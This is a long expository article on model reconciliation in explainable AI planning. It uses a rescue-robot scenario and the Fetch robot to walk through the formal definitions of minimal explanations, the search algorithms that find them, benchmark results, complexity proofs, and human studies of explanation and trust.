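# Explaining an AI System to Its Operators by Where It Differs from What They Expect

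## The task: explaining what the operator did not expect

Model reconciliation is a method for explaining an AI system's behaviour to an operator who expected it to do something else. An operator is anyone who supervises, directs or relies on the system. The system chose its behaviour using one description of the task, and the operator judges that behaviour using another. The explanation consists of selected differences between the two descriptions. The method comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal.

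Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use a disaster response to show how the disagreement arises. A robot scouts a damaged building while a human commander directs it from outside. Both start with the same blueprint, but the disaster has since opened new paths by bringing down walls and closed some old ones with rubble. The robot detects these changes as it moves, but the commander does not. When sent to survey a room, the robot heads for a passage that the commander's blueprint shows as blocked. It avoids the route the commander would have picked because rubble now fills it. To the commander, this looks like a bad route, possibly an unsafe one.

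The robot only needs to tell the commander that the passage at the bottom is open. With that correction, the robot's route works on the commander's map too, and no other route on that map is better. The commander still believes the other route is clear, because the robot deliberately leaves out the rubble there. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), who used the same scenario in their experiments with people, warn that a robot reporting every change would overload a commander, who has a whole operation to run.

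### The parts of a plan

Describing exactly what the robot and the commander disagree about requires a few terms from planning. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at some moment, such as "the robot is at waypoint 16" or "the passage from 16 to 17 is clear". An *action* has *preconditions*, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false, and a *cost*. Moving from 16 to 17 requires the robot to be at 16 and the passage to be clear. Afterwards, the robot is at 17 and no longer at 16. In symbols, an action *a* with preconditions pre(*a*) can run in a state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), where del(*a*) is the set of facts it removes and add(*a*) is the set it adds.

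A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a sequence that fails partway has infinite cost. An *optimal plan* is one with the lowest cost.

The system's model, M_S, is the description it plans from: the initial facts, the goal, and every action with its preconditions, effects and cost. The operator's model, M_O, is what the operator believes that description to be. A model difference is any single item that differs between the two. In the rescue case, all the differences are in the initial facts because only the map has changed, but the robot could also have lost the use of a hand it needs to clear rubble, or received a new goal.

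Suppose every move costs 1, the robot's route takes six moves, and the route the commander has in mind takes eight. In M_S, the eight-move route fails at the rubble, so the six-move route is the best available. In M_O, the six-move route fails, so the eight-move route is best. If the fact that the passage is open is added to M_O, the commander can see that the robot's route is two moves shorter. But if the robot's route took ten moves, the same message would leave it looking wasteful next to the eight-move route, and the robot would have to mention the rubble as well. What the robot needs to explain therefore depends on the alternative the operator is considering, even when the building, the robot and its route stay the same.

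*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether an explanation needs an optimal plan. It points out that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which mix discrete steps with continuous change, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

### Why the system's own account can fail

The obvious way for the robot to justify its route, a full proof, would not single out the fact the commander lacks. The robot could list the passages it will use, their lengths and the alternatives it ruled out, and prove from its own map that no shorter route exists. Every line would be correct, but the commander rejects one of the premises, and that premise would be unmarked among dozens of facts they already share with the robot.

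Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They argued that most earlier work on explaining plans had the planner justify its decision in terms of its own model and assumed that this would also help the human. They called this kind of account a soliloquy. They instead treated explanation as a change to the human's model, in which the planner finds a small set of corrections that make the plan optimal in that model too. The 2018 experiments were published under the same main title. In a later survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) treat the 2017 paper as the seminal work on the subject.

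The 2017 paper accepts that a soliloquy is enough for an expert "debugger", who already knows M_S or is willing to learn it, and wants to check whether the planner reasoned correctly from it. Much of the older work served this reader, from expert systems to planners that checked the correctness and quality of their own plans. The 2020 survey sorts the audience by role. The designer of a planning algorithm may want to see the search step by step. For the domain designer, who helps write the system's model, the survey marks model reconciliation as not applicable. The end user, such as the commander, is the one who needs to hear how the system's model differs from their own.

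Methods built for single decisions do not fill the gap either. A common technique for image classifiers and similar systems highlights the inputs that most influenced an output. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that, for an agent that acts over time, this technique may show what led the agent to choose one action without explaining how that action serves its longer-term objective. For example, a highlighted camera image might show the commander why the robot turned left, but not how turning left gets it to the room.

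The 2017 proposal makes some large assumptions. One is that the system already has the operator's model, written in the same planning language as its own, although the paper concedes that in practice the system would have to learn it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people, because spelling out an entire mental model would burden the person. The proposal also assumes that the operator can find the best plan from a given model as well as the planner can. If the operator can't, the commander might have a perfect map and still not see that the robot's route is the shortest. There is then no difference to report, and the commander instead needs help with the reasoning, which Chakraborti and colleagues treat as a separate problem in their survey.

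A robot can also avoid surprising the operator by acting as the operator expects, instead of explaining itself. In one version of the rescue scenario in *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), the robot must first clear a passage to do this, which takes considerable effort, and the resulting plan is not optimal on either map.

### Mental models, foils and how people explain

The operator's model is what psychologists call a *mental model*, a person's working picture of how something behaves. Here it covers what the robot can do, what its goals are and what situation it is in. It need not match the operator's picture of their own abilities. A commander who could climb over a heap of rubble need not believe that the robot can. An operator can also be surprised when no one has made an error. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who makes an excellent chess move. The move is right,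 but we still want an explanation because it does not fit our model of toddlers.

The *foil* is the behaviour that the operator expected instead. Miller (2018) uses the term in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. On Miller's reading of that literature, people ask why an event P happened instead of Q, rather than simply why P happened, and they often leave the listener to guess Q. Explanations are in this sense *contrastive*, so the right answer depends on the foil. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, the eight legs can explain the choice. They can't explain why it didn't choose octopus, because octopuses also have eight legs; the explanation is that the program only handles arthropods.

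Operators state their foils with varying precision, and the vaguer the question, the more alternatives the explanation has to address. "Why didn't you take the north corridor?" refers to one route, while "Why aren't you clearing any rubble?" refers to every plan that includes clearing rubble. "Why this route?" specifies no alternative, and the 2020 survey treats it as a question about all the other plans at once.

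Miller also finds that explanations are *selected*. An event may have a very long causal history, and people pick one or two causes from it as the explanation. Explanations are also *social*, because explainers fit them to what they think the listener believes. Miller's list has a fourth finding, that citing probabilities works less well than citing causes, but work on model reconciliation has mostly built on the other three. The 2018 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues matches each of those three properties to a part of the method. Starting from M_O makes the explanation social. Requiring the plan to be optimal in the corrected M_O makes it contrastive, since the plan is then at least as good as any foil. Keeping the number of corrections to a minimum makes it selective.

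The last of these matches is the loosest. In Miller's account, cognitive biases influence which causes people select, whereas a count treats all corrections alike. If either of two facts alone would justify the route, a count cannot distinguish between them, though a commander might find one far more informative.

### Accepting, predicting and catching errors

An explanation can achieve one aim and fail at another, so it matters what the operator should be able to do afterwards. A modest aim is acceptance, where the operator sees why the system is doing something and stops objecting. A more ambitious aim is prediction, where the operator can tell what the system will do next time. Another is error detection, where the operator notices when the system is wrong.

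The message about the open passage achieves acceptance but does much less for prediction. If asked how the robot will reach a room on the far side of the rubble, the commander will probably name the corridor that they still believe to be clear. The message may also harm error detection. If the robot's sensors mistook a shadow for an opening and the passage is shut, M_S contains a false fact and M_O the true one, yet "the passage is open" still counts as a correction that makes the plan optimal in the commander's updated model. The 2017 definition allows only changes that agree with the planner's model. The 2017 paper mentions that the human might dispute a correction and get the robot's model changed instead, but it does not develop the idea. A claim about one passage at least gives the commander something definite to check, if they think to check it.

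Experiments on other kinds of AI system confirm that an explanation can serve one of these aims without serving the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants saw the formula behind them, which used either two features of the apartment or eight. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more inclined to follow it when doing so would have helped. The model priced apartments with an odd layout far too high, and in most of the experiments people who could see a formula were less likely to correct this mistake. The difference nearly disappeared when a note on the screen flagged the apartment as unusual,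 which suggests that the formula had drawn attention away from the apartment itself.

Researchers test how well people can predict a system by asking them what it will do on cases they have not seen. They call the result simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) balanced its test cases between ones the system got right and ones it got wrong. Otherwise, a participant who knew the true answers could score well without knowing anything about the system.

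Of the three, acceptance is the easiest to mistake for success. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high-school graduates judge answers that a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) gave to entrance-exam problems too hard for most of them to check. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers judged 57.3% of them correct, and those who also saw an argument for each answer judged 66.0% correct. Two other groups, one shown the model's raw reasoning and the other shown arguments for and against each answer, tied for the best overall accuracy at 60.4%. The first group accepted 76.0% of the correct answers and the second accepted 67.7%. Their equal overall accuracy implies that the first group rejected about 45% of the wrong answers and the second about 53%. With 25 people in each group,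 these differences are only suggestive. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions, including the inaccurate ones, while the average accuracy of their decisions stayed about the same.

The aims do not always conflict. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that, on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, explanations written by a language model raised participants' agreement with correct predictions from 62.5% to 89.2% and their recovery from incorrect ones from 27.5% to 47.5%. Even with the best support, participants failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

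## Writing down both models and defining a sufficient explanation

To find the corrections an operator needs, a program must compare the system's model with the operator's model item by item. This was easy in the rescue scenario because the robot and the commander disagreed only about which passages were clear. But operators can also be wrong about the requirements and effects of a robot's actions. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues introduced an example of this with a robot called Fetch. The two models differ in only three ways, so a reader can check every possible explanation by hand.

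### Two models of one robot

Fetch is a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that it can raise and lower. Before it drives anywhere, it has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso ("crouch"), or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so that the arm can rest on the base. In the example, the robot starts at location 1 with its hand empty and has to take a block from there to location 2. Its plan has four actions: pick up, tuck, move, and put down.

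The operator agrees with the robot about the starting situation and the goal, but has a simpler machine in mind.

| Action | System's model (M_S) | Operator's model (M_O) |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Requires the robot to be at the starting point, with a tucked arm and a crouched torso | Requires the robot to be at the starting point |
| Tuck | Tucks the arm and crouches the torso | Tucks the arm |
| Crouch | Crouches the torso | Crouches the torso |

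The two models agree about picking up and putting down. Suppose also that every action costs 1. In M_O, the robot could finish in three actions by picking up the block, moving and putting it down, so the tuck looks like wasted effort. The operator lacks three facts:

- (a) moving requires a tucked arm;
- (b) moving requires a crouched torso;
- (c) tucking the arm also crouches the torso.

### Turning a model into propositions

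Planning researchers usually write such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). To compare two of them, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, break each model into propositions that each state one thing about it. They use six forms:

- *init-has-f*: fact *f* holds at the start;
- *goal-has-f*: fact *f* is part of the goal;
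- *a-has-precondition-f*: action *a* requires *f*;
- *a-has-add-effect-f*: action *a* makes *f* true;
- *a-has-del-effect-f*: action *a* makes *f* false;
- *a-has-cost-c*: action *a* costs *c*.

Γ(M) stands for the set of propositions that are true of model M. Fact (b), for instance, becomes *move-has-precondition-crouched*, which belongs to Γ(M_S) but not to Γ(M_O). The full list of differences is

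D = Γ(M_S) Δ Γ(M_O),

where Δ picks out the propositions that appear in exactly one of the two sets. For Fetch, D has three members, all missing from M_O. An operator can also believe something that is false in M_S, such as that the robot must recharge before every trip. The correction then removes a proposition.

Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, give the neatest definition of an update. It has two parts: ε⁺, a set of propositions to add, and ε⁻, a set to remove. Everything in ε⁺ must come from Γ(M_S) \ Γ(M_O), and everything in ε⁻ from Γ(M_O) \ Γ(M_S). The propositions of the updated model are

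(Γ(M_O) \ ε⁻) ∪ ε⁺,

and the size of the update is |ε⁺| + |ε⁻|. As in the 2017 paper, every edit has to agree with M_S. The 2021 paper notes that without this restriction a planner could generate "explanations" that it knows to be untrue.

The number of differences depends on how the modeller encodes the models. If moving costs 5 in M_S and 2 in M_O, the encoding produces two differences, *move-has-cost-5* and *move-has-cost-2*, though an operator would see one mistake. Making only one of the two changes would leave the action with two costs or none, so an implementation should treat the pair as a single item. The 2022 paper avoids the issue by giving every action a cost of 1.

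The level of detail matters even more. The 2021 paper states the Fetch correction for one journey, from location 1 to location 2, although the operator is wrong about moving in general. A modeller who lists every journey between two different locations separately would list 90 for a building with ten locations. Facts (a) and (b) then become 180 differences, and (c) brings the total to 181, although an operator would need to hear only three sentences. The counts below therefore use the general definition of each action.

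### What counts as an explanation

Write C(π, M) for the cost of a plan π in model M, with a failed plan costing infinity, and C\*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A *model reconciliation problem* consists of the two models and a plan π\* that is optimal for the system, so that C(π\*, M_S) = C\*(M_S). An explanation is a set of differences E, chosen from D, for which

C(π\*, M_O + E) = C\*(M_O + E).

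In other words, once the operator has accepted the corrections in E, the system's plan is optimal in the operator's model. Such a set always exists, because if the system reveals every difference, M_O becomes M_S, where the plan is optimal by assumption. The difficulty is finding a smaller set that is still sufficient.

The 2017 definition was looser. An update counted as an explanation if it narrowed the gap between the cost of the plan and the cost of the best alternative, and optimality was listed as a further requirement. The difference doesn't matter for Fetch, where the gap starts at one action and can only narrow to zero, but it does for the ten-move route in the rescue scenario. Telling the commander that the passage is open makes that route possible but not the best. Under the 2017 definition this is an explanation, even though the commander still has good reason to object. The 2021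 paper requires the two costs to be equal, but suggests accepting a small gap when the operator is not a perfect planner.

Equality is needed even when the system's plan is better than the operator expected. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues point out that showing the plan works is not enough in this case, because other errors in the operator's model can still make the plan look suboptimal. Suppose the commander expects an eight-move route, and the robot takes a six-move route through a passage that the commander believes is shut. The commander also wrongly believes that an unlocked door just past the passage would shorten the journey to four moves. Once the robot reports that the passage is open, the commander will ask why it isn't using the door.

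### The eight updated models

With three differences, the robot could reveal any of 2³ = 8 sets of facts, counting the empty set. The table shows what happens to M_O in each case.

| The operator learns | Cheapest plan in the updated M_O | The robot's plan there | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | pick up, move, put down (cost 3) | works, but costs 4 | no |
| (a) | pick up, tuck, move, put down (cost 4) | works | yes |
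| (b) | pick up, crouch, move, put down (cost 4) | fails at the move | no |
| (c) | pick up, move, put down (cost 3) | works, but costs 4 | no |
| (a), (b) | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down (cost 5) | fails at the move | no |
| (a), (c) | pick up, tuck, move, put down (cost 4) | works | yes |
| (b), (c) | pick up, tuck *or* crouch, move, put down (cost 4) | works, tied with crouching | yes |
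| (a), (b), (c) | pick up, tuck, move, put down (cost 4) | works | yes |

An operator who learns nothing, or only that tucking crouches the torso, sees no point in the tuck. If the operator learns only that moving requires a crouched torso, the plan looks impossible instead of merely wasteful, because the operator doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso.

The rows for {a} and {a, b} show that more information does not always help. Telling the operator that the arm must be tucked is enough to explain the plan. If the robot adds that the torso must be crouched, which is also true, the explanation stops working, because the operator now expects a separate crouch before the move.

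### Four requirements

The 2017 paper set out four requirements for judging an explanation, and later work has kept them.

*Completeness* is the equation above: the plan must be optimal in the updated M_O. Four of the eight sets satisfy it.

*Conciseness* means the explanation should be short, so the operator can take it in. The usual measure is the number of edits. In their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues call this only a first approximation and note that a designer could weight some corrections more than others.

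*Monotonicity* means that nothing else the operator learns about M_S can undo the explanation. Formally, E is monotonic if every set E′ with E ⊆ E′ ⊆ D is complete. The set {a} fails this test because {a, b} is not complete. The set {a, c} passes because the plan is still optimal after the operator learns (b), the only remaining fact. The 2021 paper compares a complete but non-monotonic explanation to teaching Newtonian physics at school and Einstein's at university. The guarantee covers only true differences between the models. If a colleague tells the operator something false about the robot, even a monotonic explanation can fail.

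*Computability* concerns the system's effort instead of the operator's: how hard it is to find the explanation.

These requirements conflict. The system can list every difference with almost no computation, but the list may be too long for the operator to use. To find a short list, the system may have to test many updated models and check in each one that there is no better plan than its own.

### Four kinds of explanation

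The 2017 paper also defined four kinds of explanation, which meet the requirements to different degrees.

A *plan patch* contains every difference between the two models in the actions that the plan uses, so it is easy to compute. For Fetch it contains all three facts, because (a) and (b) concern moving and (c) concerns tucking, and this is more than the operator needs. A plan patch can also omit the difference that matters. In the rescue scenario, the two models differ in the map but not in any action, so the plan patch is empty and the commander learns nothing. It also omits errors about actions that the plan does not use. If the Fetch operator believed that the robot could throw the block to location 2, a plan patch would correct any mistaken beliefs about tucking and moving but not the one about throwing.

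The *full difference* is all of D, known in the literature as a model patch explanation. It is complete because it turns M_O into M_S, and monotonic because no true differences are left to add, but it is long.

A *minimally complete explanation* (MCE) is a smallest set that makes the plan optimal. For Fetch, the MCE is {a}: "I have to tuck my arm before I move." This explanation gives the tuck a purpose and rules out the three-action plan, but it fails if the operator then reads in the manual that the torso must also be down.

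A *minimally monotonic explanation* (MME) is a smallest set that is both complete and monotonic. No single fact achieves this for Fetch, but two pairs do: {a, c} and {b, c}.

| Explanation | Complete | Monotonic | For Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | not always | not always | {a, b, c} |
| Full difference | always | always | {a, b, c} |
| MCE | always | not always | {a} |
| MME | always | always | {a, c} or {b, c} |

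An MCE is never larger than an MME, because every MME is also complete. However, an MCE lacks the MME's protection against later facts. That protection can require an explanation before the operator has any question. If an operator already knows that moving requires a tucked arm, the robot's plan makes sense to them and the MCE is empty, but the MME is {c}. A robot giving the MME would mention, unprompted, that tucking also lowers the torso, in case the operator later hears that the torso has to be down.

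The 2021 paper's comparison of the four put a question mark against the computability of both minimal explanations. The 2022 paper partly resolved this by proving that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even when every action costs 1. Most computer scientists believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP.

### When several sets are equally small

The two Fetch pairs show that there can be more than one MME, and there can also be more than one MCE. If the operator already knew that tucking crouches the torso, either (a) or (b) alone would explain the plan, so the robot would have two MCEs of one fact each. Sreedharan and colleagues trace such ties to the plan's *causal links*, each of which connects an action that makes a fact true to a later action that requires it. Here two causal links connect the tuck to the move, one through the tucked arm and one through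 the crouched torso. The operator needs to know only one of them to understand why the robot tucks.

Their paper names only {b, c} as the Fetch MME and uses it to show that an MCE need not be part of an MME. That is correct for {b, c}, which leaves out (a), but {a, c} is an equally small MME that contains the MCE. A robot that has already told the operator about the tucked arm can therefore make its explanation monotonic by adding (c), but not by adding (b) instead.

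"Minimal" can also mean either that nothing can be removed from an explanation or that no other explanation is smaller. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, restate the problem in logic. The system's knowledge entails some conclusion, the operator's knowledge does not, and the explanation supplies the missing statements. They define a *support* as a set of statements that entails the conclusion although no smaller part of it does. Finding the explanation with the fewest new statements is a separate problem. In the Fetch example, neither (b) nor (c) explains the plan alone, so nothing can be removed from {b, c}, yet it is twice the size of {a}. A program that starts from the full difference and removes facts while the plan stays optimal will end at {b, c} if it removes (a) first.

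In the formal problem, neither size nor the kind of fact involved settles which of two equally large sets to use. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) argue in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that differences in preconditions, effects and goals can all be rewritten as differences in the initial facts. For Fetch, the modeller would add an artificial starting fact, "crouching matters for moving", and change the precondition to "if crouching matters for moving, the torso is down". M_S would contain the artificial fact and M_O would not. The rewritten problem has an explanation of a given size exactly when the original has one.

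However, a brief report by Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019), *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, found that people preferred explanations about the effects of actions to others that the theory treats as equivalent. This preference can guide some choices, but not the one between the Fetch pairs, because each pair combines the effect (c) with one precondition.

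Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, proposed breaking ties with a large language model. In one version, a conventional search finds sets of edits that satisfy the formal condition, and the language model picks the most plausible set. They tried this on two related problems: repairing tasks that had no solution and repairing models in which a given plan would not run. Plausibility is a sensible guide for those problems because the program isn't given the correct model. In model reconciliation, every candidate edit is already true in M_S, so the system has to choose the one that will help this operator, and a highly plausible edit may not.

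### "Why this plan?" and "why not that plan?"

The definitions so far address the question "Why this plan?", which compares the system's plan with every alternative. An operator who asks "Why not *that* plan?" has named a specific alternative, called a foil, and the system only has to address that one. This can take fewer facts, but the operator may still have other objections and raise more foils.

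Sources disagree about whether the system's plan must cost less than a foil to defeat it. The 2021 paper requires the plan to reach the goal in the updated M_O and to cost strictly less there than the foil. The book requires only that the plan cost no more than the foil, and in their 2020 survey Chakraborti and colleagues also accept a tie. The looser rule still needs the 2021 paper's condition that the plan reach the goal. Suppose the operator asks why the robot doesn't just pick up, move and put down, and the robot replies only that moving requires a crouched torso. The foil and the robot's own plan then both fail in the updated M_O. If failed plans have infinite cost, the two are tied, and the looser rule alone would accept the reply.

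People often ask about a plan with some alternative in mind, but without naming a complete alternative plan. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90% were about why the plan did one thing and not another. The most common form, with 75 questions, was why the plan used a certain action at all. Another 35 were about why it used one action and not another at a particular point. "Why tuck?" has the most common form, and its foils are all the plans without a tuck. The study was about questions people ask when they know the planner's model well, so operators with a mistaken model may ask a different mix.

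Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by turning each one into a constraint, such as "do not tuck", adding it to the planner's model, and showing the user the resulting plan. They do not list model differences. For Fetch, no plan satisfies that constraint, so the operator would learn that the tuck is unavoidable, but not that moving requires a tucked arm. The method suits people who share the planner's model and want to explore alternatives, which is roughly what its designers assume.

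Some questions can be answered without comparing plans. The robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* carries out one action at a time under its user's guidance. If the user asks why it can't pour from a thermos, it looks up which precondition of pouring is unmet and may answer that it has to grasp the thermos first. This corrects the user's understanding of what the robot can do now without requiring an optimal plan, but it doesn't show that pouring was the best thing to do.

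How a system treats ties matters for Fetch. Suppose the robot has given {b, c}, telling the operator that moving requires a crouched torso and that tucking provides one. This is an MME, so no further true fact about the robot can make the plan look wrong. The operator now asks, "Why not crouch?" In the updated M_O, crouching has the same cost as tucking and also makes the move possible. Under the looser rule, the robot has nothing to add, since its plan is no worse than the foil. But crouching would not work, because it leaves the arm untucked, and the operator has not been told that moving requires a tucked arm. The operator may reasonably tell the robot to crouch next time, whereas {a, c} would have let them work out why crouching would not work.

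## Computing the smallest sufficient set of differences

Fetch's three differences gave only eight sets to check, but ten differences give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. To check one set, a program has to establish that no plan is better than the system's plan in the updated model, which usually requires finding an optimal plan for that model. Methods for finding an MCE or an MME are therefore designed to make as few of these checks as possible.

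### Adding differences to the operator's model

In their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues find an MCE with a search that starts at M_O and adds one true difference at a time. The search keeps a queue of candidate models, each stored with the corrections that produced it, and repeats three steps:

1. Take the candidate with the fewest corrections.
2. Find the cheapest plan in that model. If the system's plan costs no more, return the corrections and stop.
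3. Otherwise, create a new candidate for each remaining difference, by adding a proposition that the operator lacks or removing one that the operator wrongly holds. Put any candidate that is new into the queue.

The search tests smaller sets before larger ones, so the first set to pass is a smallest one. For Fetch, it first tests M_O itself, which fails. It then queues {a}, {b} and {c}. Only {a} passes, so the search stops after two to four tests in total, depending on when it takes {a}. If the designer weights the corrections, the same search returns the set with the lowest total weight instead of the one with the fewest corrections.

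Among equally small sets, a pruning rule first tries those with corrections to actions in the system's plan or in the lowest-cost rival plan, because any set that explains the plan has to change something about one of the two. Suppose the Fetch operator is also wrong about how the robot docks with its charger. Neither the robot's plan nor the three-action rival involves docking, so correcting this mistake leaves both costs unchanged and the rival still has the lower cost. The rule postpones other corrections but never discards them, because a correction can become relevant once a different plan becomes the main rival.

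Even with good ordering, the search must reject every set smaller than the MCE. If there are ten differences and the MCE contains two, the search rejects 11 sets before it tests any pair, and it may test up to 56 sets in all. If the MCE contains three, it may test up to 176.

### Withdrawing differences from the system's model

The search for an MME runs in the opposite direction. It starts at M_S, where the plan is optimal, and withdraws differences one at a time to find the largest set that the robot can safely leave out. Leaving out a set is safe if the plan stays optimal whichever of those differences the operator later learns. The explanation consists of the remaining differences.

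This search has a stronger pruning rule. If leaving out some set of facts makes the explanation fail, then leaving out any larger set that contains it is also unsafe, because the operator might learn the additional facts and be missing only the original set. The search records each set that fails and skips every larger set that contains it.

For Fetch, the robot can leave out (a) alone or (b) alone. Leaving out (c) fails the test, so the search skips every other set that includes (c). It then tests leaving out (a) and (b) together, which also fails. The robot can therefore omit only one fact, either (a) or (b), which gives the two MMEs, {b, c} and {a, c}. The search tests five of the eight models. One of the three it skips is the model for the MCE, {a}, which is complete but not monotonic.

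A short MME takes longer to find than a long one, because the search has to confirm that every combination of the omitted facts is safe. If the MME contains three of ten facts, the robot omits the other seven, which have 2⁷ = 128 combinations. On four BlocksWorld problems with ten differences, Sreedharan and colleagues' search expanded 128, 64, 32 and 32 of the 1,024 possible models, as expected for the MME sizes they report in that domain, which are three, four, five and five facts.

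### Replacing the optimality test

Both searches spend most of their effort proving that no cheaper plan exists. Sreedharan and colleagues also tried an approximate MCE search, which accepts a set of corrections if the updated model passes three simpler checks:

- the system's plan works;
- the plan costs less than it did in M_O, or the plan that the operator expected no longer works;
- every action in the system's plan has a purpose, in that it makes something true that a later action or the goal requires.

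For Fetch, this gives the right answer, since {a} passes all three checks.

The checks can also pass when the operator still has a good objection. In the version of the rescue scenario with the ten-move route, the robot could report only that its passage is open. Its route, which failed in M_O, would then work, and each move would lead to the next. The approximate search would therefore accept this explanation, even though the commander still sees a route that is two moves shorter.

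### What the 2021 benchmarks found

To test the searches, Sreedharan and colleagues used four problems from each of three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Rover (collecting data on another planet) and Logistics (delivering packages). They created each operator's model by deleting random preconditions and effects from the system's own model. The simulated operators' only errors were therefore missing propositions, so the system never had to remove false ones. Real operators are unlikely to make mistakes at random, so the figures are better evidence about the algorithms than about how long explanations will be in practice.

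| | BlocksWorld | Rover | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Plan patch | 4 to 8 | 9 or 10 | 5 |
| MCE | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 |
| MME | 3 to 5 | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Time to find the MCE | 12 to 127 s | 13 to 105 s | 71 to 100 s |
| Time to find the MME | 305 to 1,101 s | 2,018 to 3,801 s | 9 to 14 s |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, an MCE left out at least seven of the ten differences. In Logistics it left out at most one, so listing all ten for the operator would have worked almost as well.

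The rule of thumb is that an MCE is smaller than an MME. This held in BlocksWorld, but in Rover and Logistics the two were the same size, so protecting the explanation against later facts did not lengthen it. In Rover, this protection did take a lot of computing time. The slowest MME search there was the one whose explanation contained a single fact, because the program had to check every combination of the other nine. In Logistics, where almost every difference mattered, the MME search could stop after withdrawing each fact once, and it finished well before the MCE search.

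The rule that favours relevant corrections cut MCE search time by 29% to 66% in BlocksWorld but had little effect elsewhere. Judging by the plan patches, this is probably because nearly every difference in Rover and Logistics concerned an action in the system's plan, which left almost no corrections to postpone.

The approximate search returned sets of the same size as the exact search on ten of the twelve problems, usually in about the same time. On the other two, both Logistics problems, it took 36 seconds instead of 95 to 100, but it returned three differences where five were needed. An operator who received only those three would still have seen a better plan than the system's.

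A further test on four BlocksWorld problems measured how the time for an exact MCE search grows with the number of differences. The search took between 2.2 and 18.5 seconds with three differences, and between 48 and 6,850 seconds (nearly two hours) with ten. The BlocksWorld problems in the table also had ten differences, but none took much more than two minutes. Search time therefore rises steeply with the number of differences, but that number is a poor predictor of the time for any one problem.

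### Why the problem is hard

No algorithm is likely to avoid this growth in every case. Sreedharan and colleagues proved in 2022 that the problem is at the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of complexity classes with NP at its first level. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check quickly. For example, the certificate that a ten-step plan exists can be the plan itself.

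Suppose someone claims that an explanation of size *k* exists and produces it. A program can easily count the corrections and confirm that the system's plan works. But it also has to rule out every shorter plan, and there may be exponentially many. The question therefore has two layers:

there is an update E of size *k* such that, for every plan ρ shorter than π\*, π\* works in M_O + E and ρ does not.

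Problems of the form "there is an X such that for every Y, a condition holds" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. The proof assumes that every action has a cost of 1, so a lower-cost plan is always shorter.

Sreedharan and colleagues show that the problem is among the hardest in its class by building a reconciliation problem from an arbitrary logical formula of this form. The explanation sets the values of X by changing facts about the initial state. A candidate shorter plan sets the values of Y with its first few actions and can then reach the goal only if the formula is false. An explanation that rules out every shorter plan therefore exists exactly when some choice of X makes the formula true for every Y. The two models in this construction differ only in their initial facts, so limiting the disagreement to such facts does not make the general problem easier. Pure route-finding is an easier special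 case, because a program can find the shortest route on a map quickly.

Explaining a plan is still easier than planning in general, assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, as most researchers believe. Deciding whether a planning problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, partly because the shortest solution may be exponentially long, and PSPACE contains the whole hierarchy. In model reconciliation, the program already has the system's plan and can ignore any other plan that is at least as long. Finding a small explanation is hard, but finding *some* explanation is trivial, because the full difference always works and a program can list it in time proportional to its length.

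Much of that difficulty comes from optimality. Sreedharan and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Songtuan Lin and Pascal Bercher that editing a model just enough for a given plan to run is NP-complete in most cases. The problem is easier when an operator doubts only whether the plan will work, not whether it is the best one. Sheng and Bercher (2026), in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, used temporal logic to specify which plans a repaired model should allow. They found that complexity similarly rose from NP through Σ₂ᵖ to PSPACE as they permitted richer specifications.

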